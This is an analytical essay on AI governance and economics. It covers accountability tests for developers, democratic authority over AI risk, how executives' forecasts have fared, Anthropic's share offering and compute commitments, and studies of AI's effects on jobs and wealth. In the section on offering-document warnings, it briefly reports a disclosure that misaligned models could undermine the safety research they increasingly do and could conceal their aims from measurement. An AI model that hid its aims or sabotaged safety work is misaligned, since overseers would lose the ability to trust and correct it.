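Companies could answer all of this with reassuring generalities, so the paper sets a minimum. An answer must name a person who is responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement began or will begin, and include a number outsiders can check. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers, or admit that neither has happened.

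"Our safety committee can pause any release" gives no names, dates, figures or outside verification. A good answer might be that a named executive has had the power to halt training since 1 March, that staff challenged 12 of the company's 40 recorded major decisions and changed 5, and that outside observers watched a test of the halt procedure in June. The number of changed decisions is more informative than the number of halts, because frequent halts can mean either that supervisors are alert or that earlier work was careless.

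The demand for a tested stop reflects experience in other industries. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The test has limits, some of which the paper admits. Three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may gain if companies adopt it. For now, the paper proposes only that companies publish their answers. A supervisor with the power to stop a company would come later, first by contract and then by law, because a company can walk away from a contract when it matters most. The test also measures control rather than consent. A company could give a named employee a well-tested stop and still lack the public's permission to run the risk. If an independent supervisor held the stop, the company would be accountable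 to someone, but the arrangement could not be called democratic unless the supervisor had a mandate from a public body.

### Inventions, customers and courts

Defenders of private development point out that nobody held a vote on the printing press, the car or the internet. One reply is that governments helped develop the technologies that most resemble advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications as examples, and describes private control of AI as a departure from them. This reply mostly fails because a government can develop a technology without the public's consent, as the American government did when it built the atomic bomb in secret.

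A better reply is that societies usually had time to learn from an invention's harms. Cars spread over decades, and legislators could set speed limits and require seat belts as deaths mounted. Legislators can reasonably handle scams and bad advice from chatbots the same way, so the objection succeeds against a demand for prior approval of every AI product. It fails for irreversible harms, because a law passed after the first catastrophe may come too late.

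A related defence is that elected politicians have authorised the companies by choosing not to stop them. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, for example, was an elected official's decision. The claim that developers have no authorisation at all is therefore too strong. But permission means little if the person who gives it does not know what it covers, and developers know far more about their unreleased systems than any legislator does.

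Customers and courts also restrain companies. Unhappy customers can leave, but Hamilton notes that opting out of the largest technology companies' services now brings extreme disadvantages, and that people who leave still live under the politicians and laws that other users' opinions help produce. A patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may not be a customer of the AI's developer.

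Courts are the stronger part of this defence because they can help people who were never customers. Veitch doubts that courts can do enough. Legal ideas such as intention and causation are hard to apply to autonomous agents, companies can move between countries more easily than law enforcement can, and governments that buy AI for policing and security may prefer to keep its workings secret. Even with these difficulties, a fraud victim with good evidence may well win.

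A more basic limit on lawsuits is that the damage could exceed everything the developer is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The average cost to the world is $20 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own average cost is at most $1 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore makes it weigh at most a twentieth of the risk. If the catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to sue. Courts can hold developers somewhat accountable for ordinary harms, but very little for the catastrophes that their own staff describe.

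### Whether democracies can do better

The most troubling objection is that existing democracies may be too weak or too unequal to give anyone legitimate authority over AI. Some people who want public control share this worry. Seth Lazar, who co-wrote *AGI and Democracy*, writes in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* that liberal democratic institutions are sliding into "mutually reinforcing crises". *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* adds that AI influences democratic processes, so the voters who are supposed to control it may form their opinions partly through it. Elected leaders can also be less cautious than the companies. Austin reports that President Trump threatened developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down, although polls suggest that most Americans favour a pause.

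A strong state could be dangerous too. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that governments could use AGI to watch and control their citizens, or could become too weak to govern private groups that have it. A critic who worries only about companies might therefore support measures that let the state dominate people instead.

The argument from imposed risk requires public authority over the gravest decisions about AI. A legislature or a regulator could exercise that authority without asking citizens to vote on the design of every model, so the argument does not depend on whether greater public participation is desirable, which is disputed. *Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and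 colleagues, 2025) replies that eight common arguments against democratising AI rest on misconceptions.

Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin, carries an essay arguing that people should respond to failing democratic institutions by repairing them, not by sidelining democracy. This succeeds as a reply about authority, because a company's board has even less standing to decide for people than a parliament that millions of them elected. Voters can also remove a bad government but not a chief executive. The reply is incomplete on results, since a legitimate government can still make worse decisions than a competent company. Critics who want public control must also show that it would be good enough to be worth having, which the argument about authority cannot show.

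Most frontier developers are American, but the risks extend to everyone. Even a perfectly democratic US decision would represent only about 4 per cent of the people it put at risk. Hamilton concludes that people need institutions above the nation state, but Abiri doubts that people in different countries would accept a single set of global rules as their own.

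## Whether the forecasts follow the evidence or the money

Outsiders can't see whether a company's chief executive believes a forecast, but they can check how earlier forecasts turned out and what people did when acting on their stated beliefs went against their own interests. Some forecasts are about capability, meaning what AI systems will be able to do, such as prove a theorem, and others are about what people will get from AI, such as faster growth or longer lives. An executive can be right about capability and wrong about benefit, because employers may take years to make good use of a system that already works.

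### Forecasts of what AI can do

In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and in mathematics it did. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, guiding the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

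Altman had not said what would count as a "novel insight", so he could have claimed success with a minor new result, but the proofs went far beyond that.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that there was a decent chance of "powerful AI" within one to two years and a very strong chance within a few. His definition includes proving unsolved theorems, which AI has now done. It also requires a system to outperform the most capable people at almost any work they can do on a computer, and success in mathematics is weak evidence of that. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu argues that AI will learn slowly where success depends on context and nobody can measure it objectively. A computer can check even a proof that was extremely difficult to find, but no such check exists for whether a hospital ward is run well.

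The sceptics' record on capability is mixed. The proofs do not refute the 76 per cent of AI researchers who doubted in early 2025 that scaling alone would produce AGI, because a system can excel at mathematics without matching people at most kinds of mental work. Developers have also changed their methods while adding computing power, so even if AGI arrived, it might not show that scaling alone was enough. But anyone who took the survey to mean that progress would soon stall was wrong, and AI Now's phrase about the "shallowness" of AI models seems much less apt today.

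AI Now also wrote in 2025 that no profit-making uses of AI were on the horizon. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third, largely because it rented expensive computers at short notice. Over the first nine months it lost about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or roughly four cents per dollar. Anthropic is not yet reliably profitable, but it is close enough to make AI Now's statement look wrong.

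### Forecasts of what society will gain

Amodei has suggested that AI might make growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year possible. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts American economic growth since 1947 at about 3 per cent a year. At that rate the economy doubles in about 23 years. At 10 per cent it would double in just over seven, and at 20 per cent in under four.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024, gives a far lower estimate. It starts from Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy from making a task cheaper is roughly the task's share of total costs multiplied by the percentage saving. For example, if bookkeeping made up 1 per cent of all costs and AI made it 20 per cent cheaper, the economy could produce the same output with 0.2 per cent fewer resources.

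Acemoglu then needed two numbers, which he gives in his column *Don’t Believe the AI Hype*. Studies of people writing with ChatGPT and of customer service staff with AI assistants suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27 per cent on average. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the overall saving was 14.4 per cent. He put the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years at about 4.6 per cent. MIT Sloan explains that this counts only tasks that AI could do profitably. The calculation is therefore:

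4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

This is the increase over the whole decade in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, and it amounts to less than 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu's first draft put the increase over the decade at 0.71 per cent. He regards even the lower figure as a ceiling, because the studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expected national output to rise by more, between 1.1 and 1.6 per cent over the decade, because companies would also invest more.

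Both numbers in this forecast came from research on earlier models, which could not have proved a notable theorem. Better models should raise both the share of tasks and the saving, but a larger share of tasks would not be enough to reach Amodei's figures. If AI affected every task in the economy and still saved 14.4 per cent on each, the gain would be 14.4 per cent, whereas two years of growth at 10 per cent would add 21 per cent. To get near that, AI would have to make most work vastly cheaper or do something other than existing tasks, such as make scientific discoveries at many times the present rate. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Acemoglu's framework has four channels through which AI could raise productivity. His headline estimate includes only two, automating tasks and helping workers do them.

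The estimate also depends on how fast companies adopt AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its adoption timeline on the spread of earlier technologies such as computers, and warns that its data cover only AI's first effects.

By late 2026 AI was widely used, but most employees did not use it daily and most companies reported no effect on profit. A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms did. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on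 their operating profit, a share no higher than before.

Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, and that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue allows a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. It was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year. If customers save two dollars for every dollar they pay, their net gain is also $68 billion a year. Acemoglu allowed for a gain of 0.66 per cent from AI as a whole over ten years, which is about $200 billion of America's roughly $30 trillion output. One company's customers would already have about a third of that.

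The two-for-one return is an assumption, and many of these customers are outside the United States. If companies are mostly paying for experiments, the gain could be close to zero, and judging by McKinsey's figure, many have gained little so far. Still, Acemoglu's estimate may well be too low. Even an effect five times as large would add only about a third of a percentage point to yearly growth, far short of 10 per cent.

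National statistics cannot yet show whether Acemoglu is right. American productivity has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1947, and nobody could reliably detect a rise to 2.07 per cent in a few years of data. Growth of 10 per cent would be obvious almost at once, but Amodei's forecast depends on powerful AI, so the lack of such growth so far does not disprove it.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
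| --- | --- |
| Altman, June 2025: systems with new insights in 2026 | Right, at least in mathematics |
| Altman, June 2025: robots that do real-world tasks, perhaps in 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman, after GPT-4 in 2023: faster economic effects than have occurred | Wrong on timing, as he conceded in August 2026 |
| Amodei, January 2026: powerful AI, perhaps within one to two years | Not yet due; partly met |
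| Amodei: growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible | Untested |
| Most AI researchers surveyed in early 2025: scaling alone unlikely to produce AGI | Unsettled |
| AI Now Institute, 2025: no profit-making uses on the horizon | Wrong for at least one company in one quarter |
| Acemoglu, 2024: at most 0.66 per cent more productivity in ten years | Not due until 2034; possibly too low |

The optimists have predicted AI capabilities more accurately than the speed of economic change. One likely reason is that developers see their next models months before anyone else, but have no such advantage in predicting how hospitals, banks and governments will use them. A chief executive's forecast about next year's models therefore deserves more credit than one about economic growth, even if the executive has the same financial interest in both.

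### The size of the stake

Anthropic's leaders predicted a transformed world while selling shares in the company. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's belief that AI will change every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. Amodei told investors in a video that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

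On 18 November Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold 956 million of the shares, so each extra dollar on the price brought it $956 million. Parekh reports that OpenAI's offering is now expected in 2027, so Altman may soon have a similar incentive.

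Anthropic also needs money for the computing it has promised to buy. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion of these commitments in October, and they had grown to $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026).

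Anthropic's payments are spread over almost two decades. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. To cover that alone, without salaries and other costs, revenue would have to average at least 57 per cent above the third-quarter rate. Revenue grew by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters alone.

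These contracts give Anthropic a strong reason to keep investors hopeful, but they are also evidence of what its leaders believe, because a company that privately expected AI to fail would be foolish to sign them. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a demand scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects demand to be higher about nine times in ten. Even so, signing the contracts required only a belief in fast-growing sales. Anthropic could reasonably have signed them expecting AI to be a very successful office product, without expecting it to cure diseases or double a country's growth rate. If sales fall short, shareholders and suppliers will bear much of the loss.

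### The warnings in the offering document

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages of Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. Many are ordinary business risks, but they include the warning of existential risk that had already leaked. Anthropic also disclosed that its models do a growing share of its safety research, which misaligned models could undermine, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline because models have become better at concealing their aims. It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

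These pages are weak evidence that Anthropic means what it says about danger, because the law requires such warnings. The regulation, which the National Law Review reprints, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". Ervine (2026), in *Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator’s ‘Judgment Day’?*, explains that the warnings also protect a company against lawsuits, since investors cannot easily complain about a danger they were told of.

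By October 2026 Anthropic could hardly have left extinction out of its published warning, because Amodei had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent and Evan Hubinger's estimate was also public. Even if the company's lawyers had thought the risk was nonsense, they would have wanted a paragraph on it. Sincere and cynical managers would have published much the same warning, so it barely helps an outsider tell which kind runs the company.

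The tone of the prospectus is slightly more informative. In Mowshowitz's close reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". If talk of doom attracted investors, one would expect more of it in a document meant to sell them shares. The restraint suggests that Anthropic or its lawyers expected such talk to put buyers off, although investors had already heard stronger warnings elsewhere.

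The document is more useful as a source of facts because a company that misstates its revenue or its models' known behaviour to investors risks being sued. Rijo quotes an addition to the November filing, which says that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. That statement deserves more weight than a similar remark in an interview, though it is both a safety disclosure and an attractive thing to tell shareholders. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves itself as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

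### Separating belief from interest

One approach is to compare forecasters with different stakes. Acemoglu, who does not sell AI, expected it to add at most 1.6 per cent to American output in ten years. Goldman Sachs, which later became one of the two lead banks in Anthropic's share sale, predicted 7 per cent for the world, according to MIT Sloan. Amodei, who runs an AI company, has suggested 10 to 20 per cent every year. In these three cases, larger stakes go with larger forecasts, as we would expect if money drove them.

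But people also choose their stakes according to what they expect. Someone who expects AI to transform the world has good reason to found an AI company, while someone who expects a 1 per cent gain will probably do something else. Forecasts would therefore tend to match financial interests even if everyone were sincere. Academics have interests too. Acemoglu's reputation, for example, is tied to the view that technology often disappoints workers.

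Statements that people made before they had much to gain help show whether their forecasts follow the evidence or the money. Altman warned about superhuman AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Amodei writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that AI improves predictably with more computing power and training. They published that work in 2020, while most of them worked at OpenAI and a year before they founded Anthropic. They were therefore confident in rapid progress before they held shares in a trillion-dollar company, although they already had careers in the field. None of this early work supports a forecast of 10 per cent growth.

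Resignations can be more telling because people who resign give something up. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Some people suspected a stunt ahead of the share sale. The State of AI, a news site, grants that talk of doom has been good for Anthropic but finds that the theory fits the details poorly. The strength of the resignation as evidence depends on what Coxon gave up. Employees who leave a technology company commonly keep the shares they have already earned and lose the rest, so he may have lost a fortune or rather little. In either case, his departure is evidence that fear of AI inside the companies is sincere, but it doesn't help establish whether the companies are sincere in promising abundance.

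Share sales could indicate whether insiders believe the forecasts. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, about 2.4 per cent, worth roughly $2 billion. Insiders who thought the price rested on hype would want to sell as much as possible. However, they usually have to agree not to sell for some months after a listing, so what they do once they can sell freely will be more revealing. Even then, someone whose whole fortune is in one company may sensibly sell some shares while fully believing the forecast.

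The best test would have executives and outsiders with no stake put probabilities on the same dated questions, such as whether American productivity will grow by more than 4 per cent in 2028. The Brier score, a standard measure, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, an executive who had given it 90 per cent would score 0.81, and an outsider who had given it 30 per cent would score 0.09. If executives regularly overestimated the probabilities, and did so more just before they raised money, their interests would be the likely cause. If they scored better than the outsiders, they probably knew something the outsiders did not.

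Companies' internal forecasts would be even better evidence. Anthropic must have estimates of demand, since it plans around the 10th percentile, and a large gap between those estimates and its public statements would be hard to explain innocently. To measure AI's benefits, economists could compare similar firms that adopted it at different times. They could also remeasure the two numbers in Acemoglu's calculation, which are how many tasks AI now does profitably and how much it saves on each.

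## Who has gained and lost so far

AI's two most visible effects on incomes have been on shareholders in AI companies, who have made very large gains, at least on paper, and on young Americans, who are finding it harder to get a first job in occupations where AI can do much of the work. The shareholders' gains are easy to confirm from share prices, but economists still dispute how much of the young workers' difficulty AI has caused.

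### Young workers in exposed occupations

Much of the dispute is about one study of payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses anonymous data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and follows the same firms from January 2021, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The three Stanford economists first released the study in August 2025 and have since extended it to June 2026.

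One study sorted occupations into five groups by how well a language model could do their tasks, then tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were now 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 elsewhere, or 19 per cent fewer, which is the study's main result. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, though the original release gave 13 per cent because it used a method that adjusts for shocks to individual firms. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

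Employers did this mainly by hiring fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Judging by Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, the losses were largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. In occupations where people mostly work alongside it, employment was flat or rising, especially for older staff. One possible reason for the drop in young hires is that AI is good at using knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer.

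The number of jobs involved is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole 21-percentage-point gap between the groups, that would come to at most 1.2 per cent of jobs in the sample (10% × 57% × 21%). Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

The study's main weakness is that education may explain part of its result. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the difference shrinks to about 9 points after the economists adjust for the share of people in each occupation with degrees. Employers may want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or graduates may do the work that AI does best, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to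 isolate. Exposed occupations had also diverged from others during the pandemic, and the recent gap is wider in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms, than in national surveys.

The timing of the hiring decline has also raised doubts about AI's role. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates poorly explain a decline so concentrated in entry-level hiring. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. With further adjustments, the decline among young workers becomes noticeable only in 2024. This later date weakens the claim that ChatGPT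 changed hiring immediately, but it makes an effect from AI more plausible, because the models of 2022 could do little of anyone's job.

A second set of data points to the same conclusion. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing their jobs any faster.

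### Studies that found no effect

ADP's records do not show whether an employer uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked about AI use in a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes in pay between chatbot users and similar people who did not use chatbots. If both groups' pay rose by 5 per cent, for example, the estimated effect would be zero.

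The estimates were very close to zero and precise enough to rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2 per cent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at employers that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for young workers' difficulties.

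It has two limits. The records stop in December 2024, when AI agents could do much less than they can now, and comparing adopters with non-adopters misses any harm that affects both. For example, a design studio that has never used AI may stop hiring because it is losing clients to a rival that does, and a bank may leave junior posts empty because it expects AI to do those jobs next year.

American surveys also show little effect of AI on unemployment. SIEPR calculates that unemployment rose after 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. This conflicts with Kaymak's finding, perhaps partly because SIEPR used a 2021 exposure rating, which predates ChatGPT. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was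 looking for work and AI was more widespread than in any earlier year. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that national surveys are too imprecise for groups this narrow and could miss a moderate effect.

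The Budget Lab at Yale checks whether the mix of occupations across the whole economy is shifting away from jobs that AI could do. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a largely stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026.

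Most of these results can be true together. If about 1 per cent of jobs went missing, all among people in their early twenties, the country's occupational mix would barely change. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. The Danish finding about employers is harder to reconcile with the others, and AI's share of the blame will remain uncertain until someone repeats that study with data from 2026.

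### Layoffs and Amodei's prediction

Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted a record 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. The number rose to 20,992 in November, bringing the total since 2023 to 214,218, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

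Employers cited AI for 28 per cent of the job cuts they announced in November 2026. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing it (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). But overall, employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41 per cent fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

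Counts of job cuts attributed to AI leave out the junior jobs that employers never advertise, which seem to account for most of the harm. They also include cuts by companies that would rather blame AI than admit to weak sales or overhiring during the pandemic. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, so those jobs go whether or not the software can do the work.

AI has created jobs too. Goldman estimates that since 2022, construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the normal trend. Lichtenberg cautions against comparing this figure with the layoffs, because it is an estimate, not a count, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. A laid-off copywriter is also unlikely to become an electrician in time to benefit.

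In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. The first of those dates has passed, and nothing close to this has happened. Unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A rate of 10 per cent would mean about 10 million more Americans out of work, more than 45 times the AI layoffs that Challenger has counted since 2023.

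About three and a half years remain before Amodei's deadline of May 2030. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure widened by four percentage points in eleven months. At that pace it would reach 50 per cent in the middle of 2033, three years after the deadline, and even then it would not mean that half the jobs had gone, because part of the gap comes from growth in other occupations. The prediction can come true only if the effect speeds up a great deal, which Amodei expects. In January 2026 he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and explained that he had allowed up to five years because companies are slow to adopt new technology. He also repeated his range of one to five years, eight months after first giving it. May 2030 is still the fair deadline, because a forecast could never be tested if its deadline moved each time it was repeated.

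Job losses from AI could rise quickly in a recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by Goldman economist Joseph Briggs on how earlier technologies replaced workers. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not return to its old level afterwards. Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9 per cent of workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade. This is still a huge number, though far lower than Amodei predicts. Because past losses came in recessions, few layoffs in a growing economy are only weak evidence that few will come.

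Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that AI layoffs are hurting workers aged 35 and over the most, with job searches that last about five weeks longer. Young people are mostly affected by not being hired, while older workers may lose a job they rely on to pay a mortgage.

### What shareholders have gained

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. Not counting the roughly $80 billion the company raised in that sale, its existing owners gained about $1 trillion in nine months, less any money it raised in between. They include the founders, staff, investment funds, and Google and Amazon, whose own shares are in millions of people's pensions. Some of the gain therefore reaches ordinary savers, but not much, because a small part of the population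 owns most shares.

Nearly all of this wealth is still on paper, since existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock in the offering. According to Amodei, all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their wealth to charity, and employees have pledged shares worth billions, which the company has promised to match. Such gifts could do a great deal of good, but the people who made the money would still choose who benefits. A founder with $10 billion, for example, would keep $2 billion and decide who received the other $8 billion.

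As a rough comparison, if all 214,218 people in Challenger's AI count had earned $100,000 a year and never worked again, they would lose about $21 billion a year. A 5 per cent return on $1 trillion would give the owners of one company $50 billion a year. However, workers who lost their jobs have already lost their salaries, while the owners' gain reflects profits that investors hope for. A bad quarter could wipe out much of that gain.

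Elon Musk's fortune in January 2026 equalled about 2.3 per cent of American output, slightly more than the 2 per cent that Amodei gives for Rockefeller's. The comparison shows that wealth is extremely concentrated, but not that AI caused the concentration. Musk made most of his money from electric cars and rockets, and Amodei says the record came before most of AI's economic impact. The percentage also depends heavily on share prices. If they doubled while output stayed the same, Musk's figure would roughly double without any worker losing money.

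Amodei projects AI and chip companies worth $30 trillion, or ten times their projected yearly revenue of $3 trillion. That multiple is modest by current standards, since investors in November valued Anthropic at about 22 times its yearly revenue, based on its third-quarter rate. The revenue projection is much more ambitious, at about 44 times what Anthropic takes in, and Amodei expects it only if his "country of geniuses" arrives.

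AI layoffs are still far too few to noticeably change the labour share, which ought to show whether owners are gaining at workers' expense. Goldman's figure of 208,000 is about 0.12 per cent of American workers. If all of them stayed unemployed and all their pay went to shareholders, a labour share of 60 per cent would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Ordinary swings in profits can easily change it by more. The labour share also counts stock given to employees as pay, so when an AI company's engineers receive stock worth millions, a windfall for a few thousand people can make workers as a whole look better off.

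### What users gain, and which users

Many people get more from AI than they pay for it, a benefit that economists call consumer surplus. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot but is charged $20 gains $30 a month. Someone who uses a free version but would pay $10 for it gains $10. Sales figures don't include this benefit, so researchers have to ask people how much money they would accept to give up the service. The answers can overstate what society gains. For example, a job applicant may value AI highly because it writes a better cover letter and so helps them get a job that would otherwise have gone to a rival.

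Workers who use AI have received little of the benefit as pay. At Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, 19 per cent of workers told Humlum and Vestergaard that they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks, and their earnings did not change. The gain must have gone to employers or customers, or into making the job more pleasant. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who moved to a different occupation than for other workers, but these users are too few to raise the average. AI may also not be the cause, since people often change jobs because they have found better pay.

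In experiments, AI has often helped the least skilled workers most. SIEPR describes a call centre where an AI assistant helped staff resolve 15 per cent more problems per hour overall, and 30 per cent more among new and less skilled staff. The best staff got no faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. Programmers finished tasks 56 per cent faster with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and the less experienced ones gained most.

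In Kenya, by contrast, less skilled small business owners who got an AI assistant ended up with lower revenue and profits than similar owners who did not. They tended to act on generic advice that did not suit their business, while more skilled owners picked out the suggestions that did. A caller's billing problem usually has a standard solution, but whether to open a second shop depends on the street, the customers and the owner's savings. AI seems to narrow skill gaps in routine work and widen them where people have to judge its advice.

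These experiments cover only people who already have a job or a business. A call centre whose beginners perform like experienced staff may decide it needs fewer beginners. AI could therefore make novices more productive while making entry-level jobs harder to get.

### Who pays for the electricity

People who never use AI may still pay for it through their electricity bills. When a large data centre connects to the grid, the local utility may have to build power lines, substations and generating plants, and it normally recovers the cost from its customers. For example, if the work costs $100 million a year and the data centre pays 60 per cent, a million households sharing the rest would each pay an extra $40 a year. The added demand can also push up the market price of power for everyone, even if the data centre pays for its own connections in full. But a big customer that pays more than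 its share of the grid's fixed costs leaves less for households to cover.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI companies should cover such increases and says that Anthropic has pledged to do so. He thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider anxiety about AI and the economy. That may be true of many protesters, but a household with a higher bill has a reasonable complaint whatever it thinks of AI. The pledge binds only Anthropic, and it depends on working out how much of an increase is due to data centres, since fuel prices, storms and ageing equipment also raise bills.

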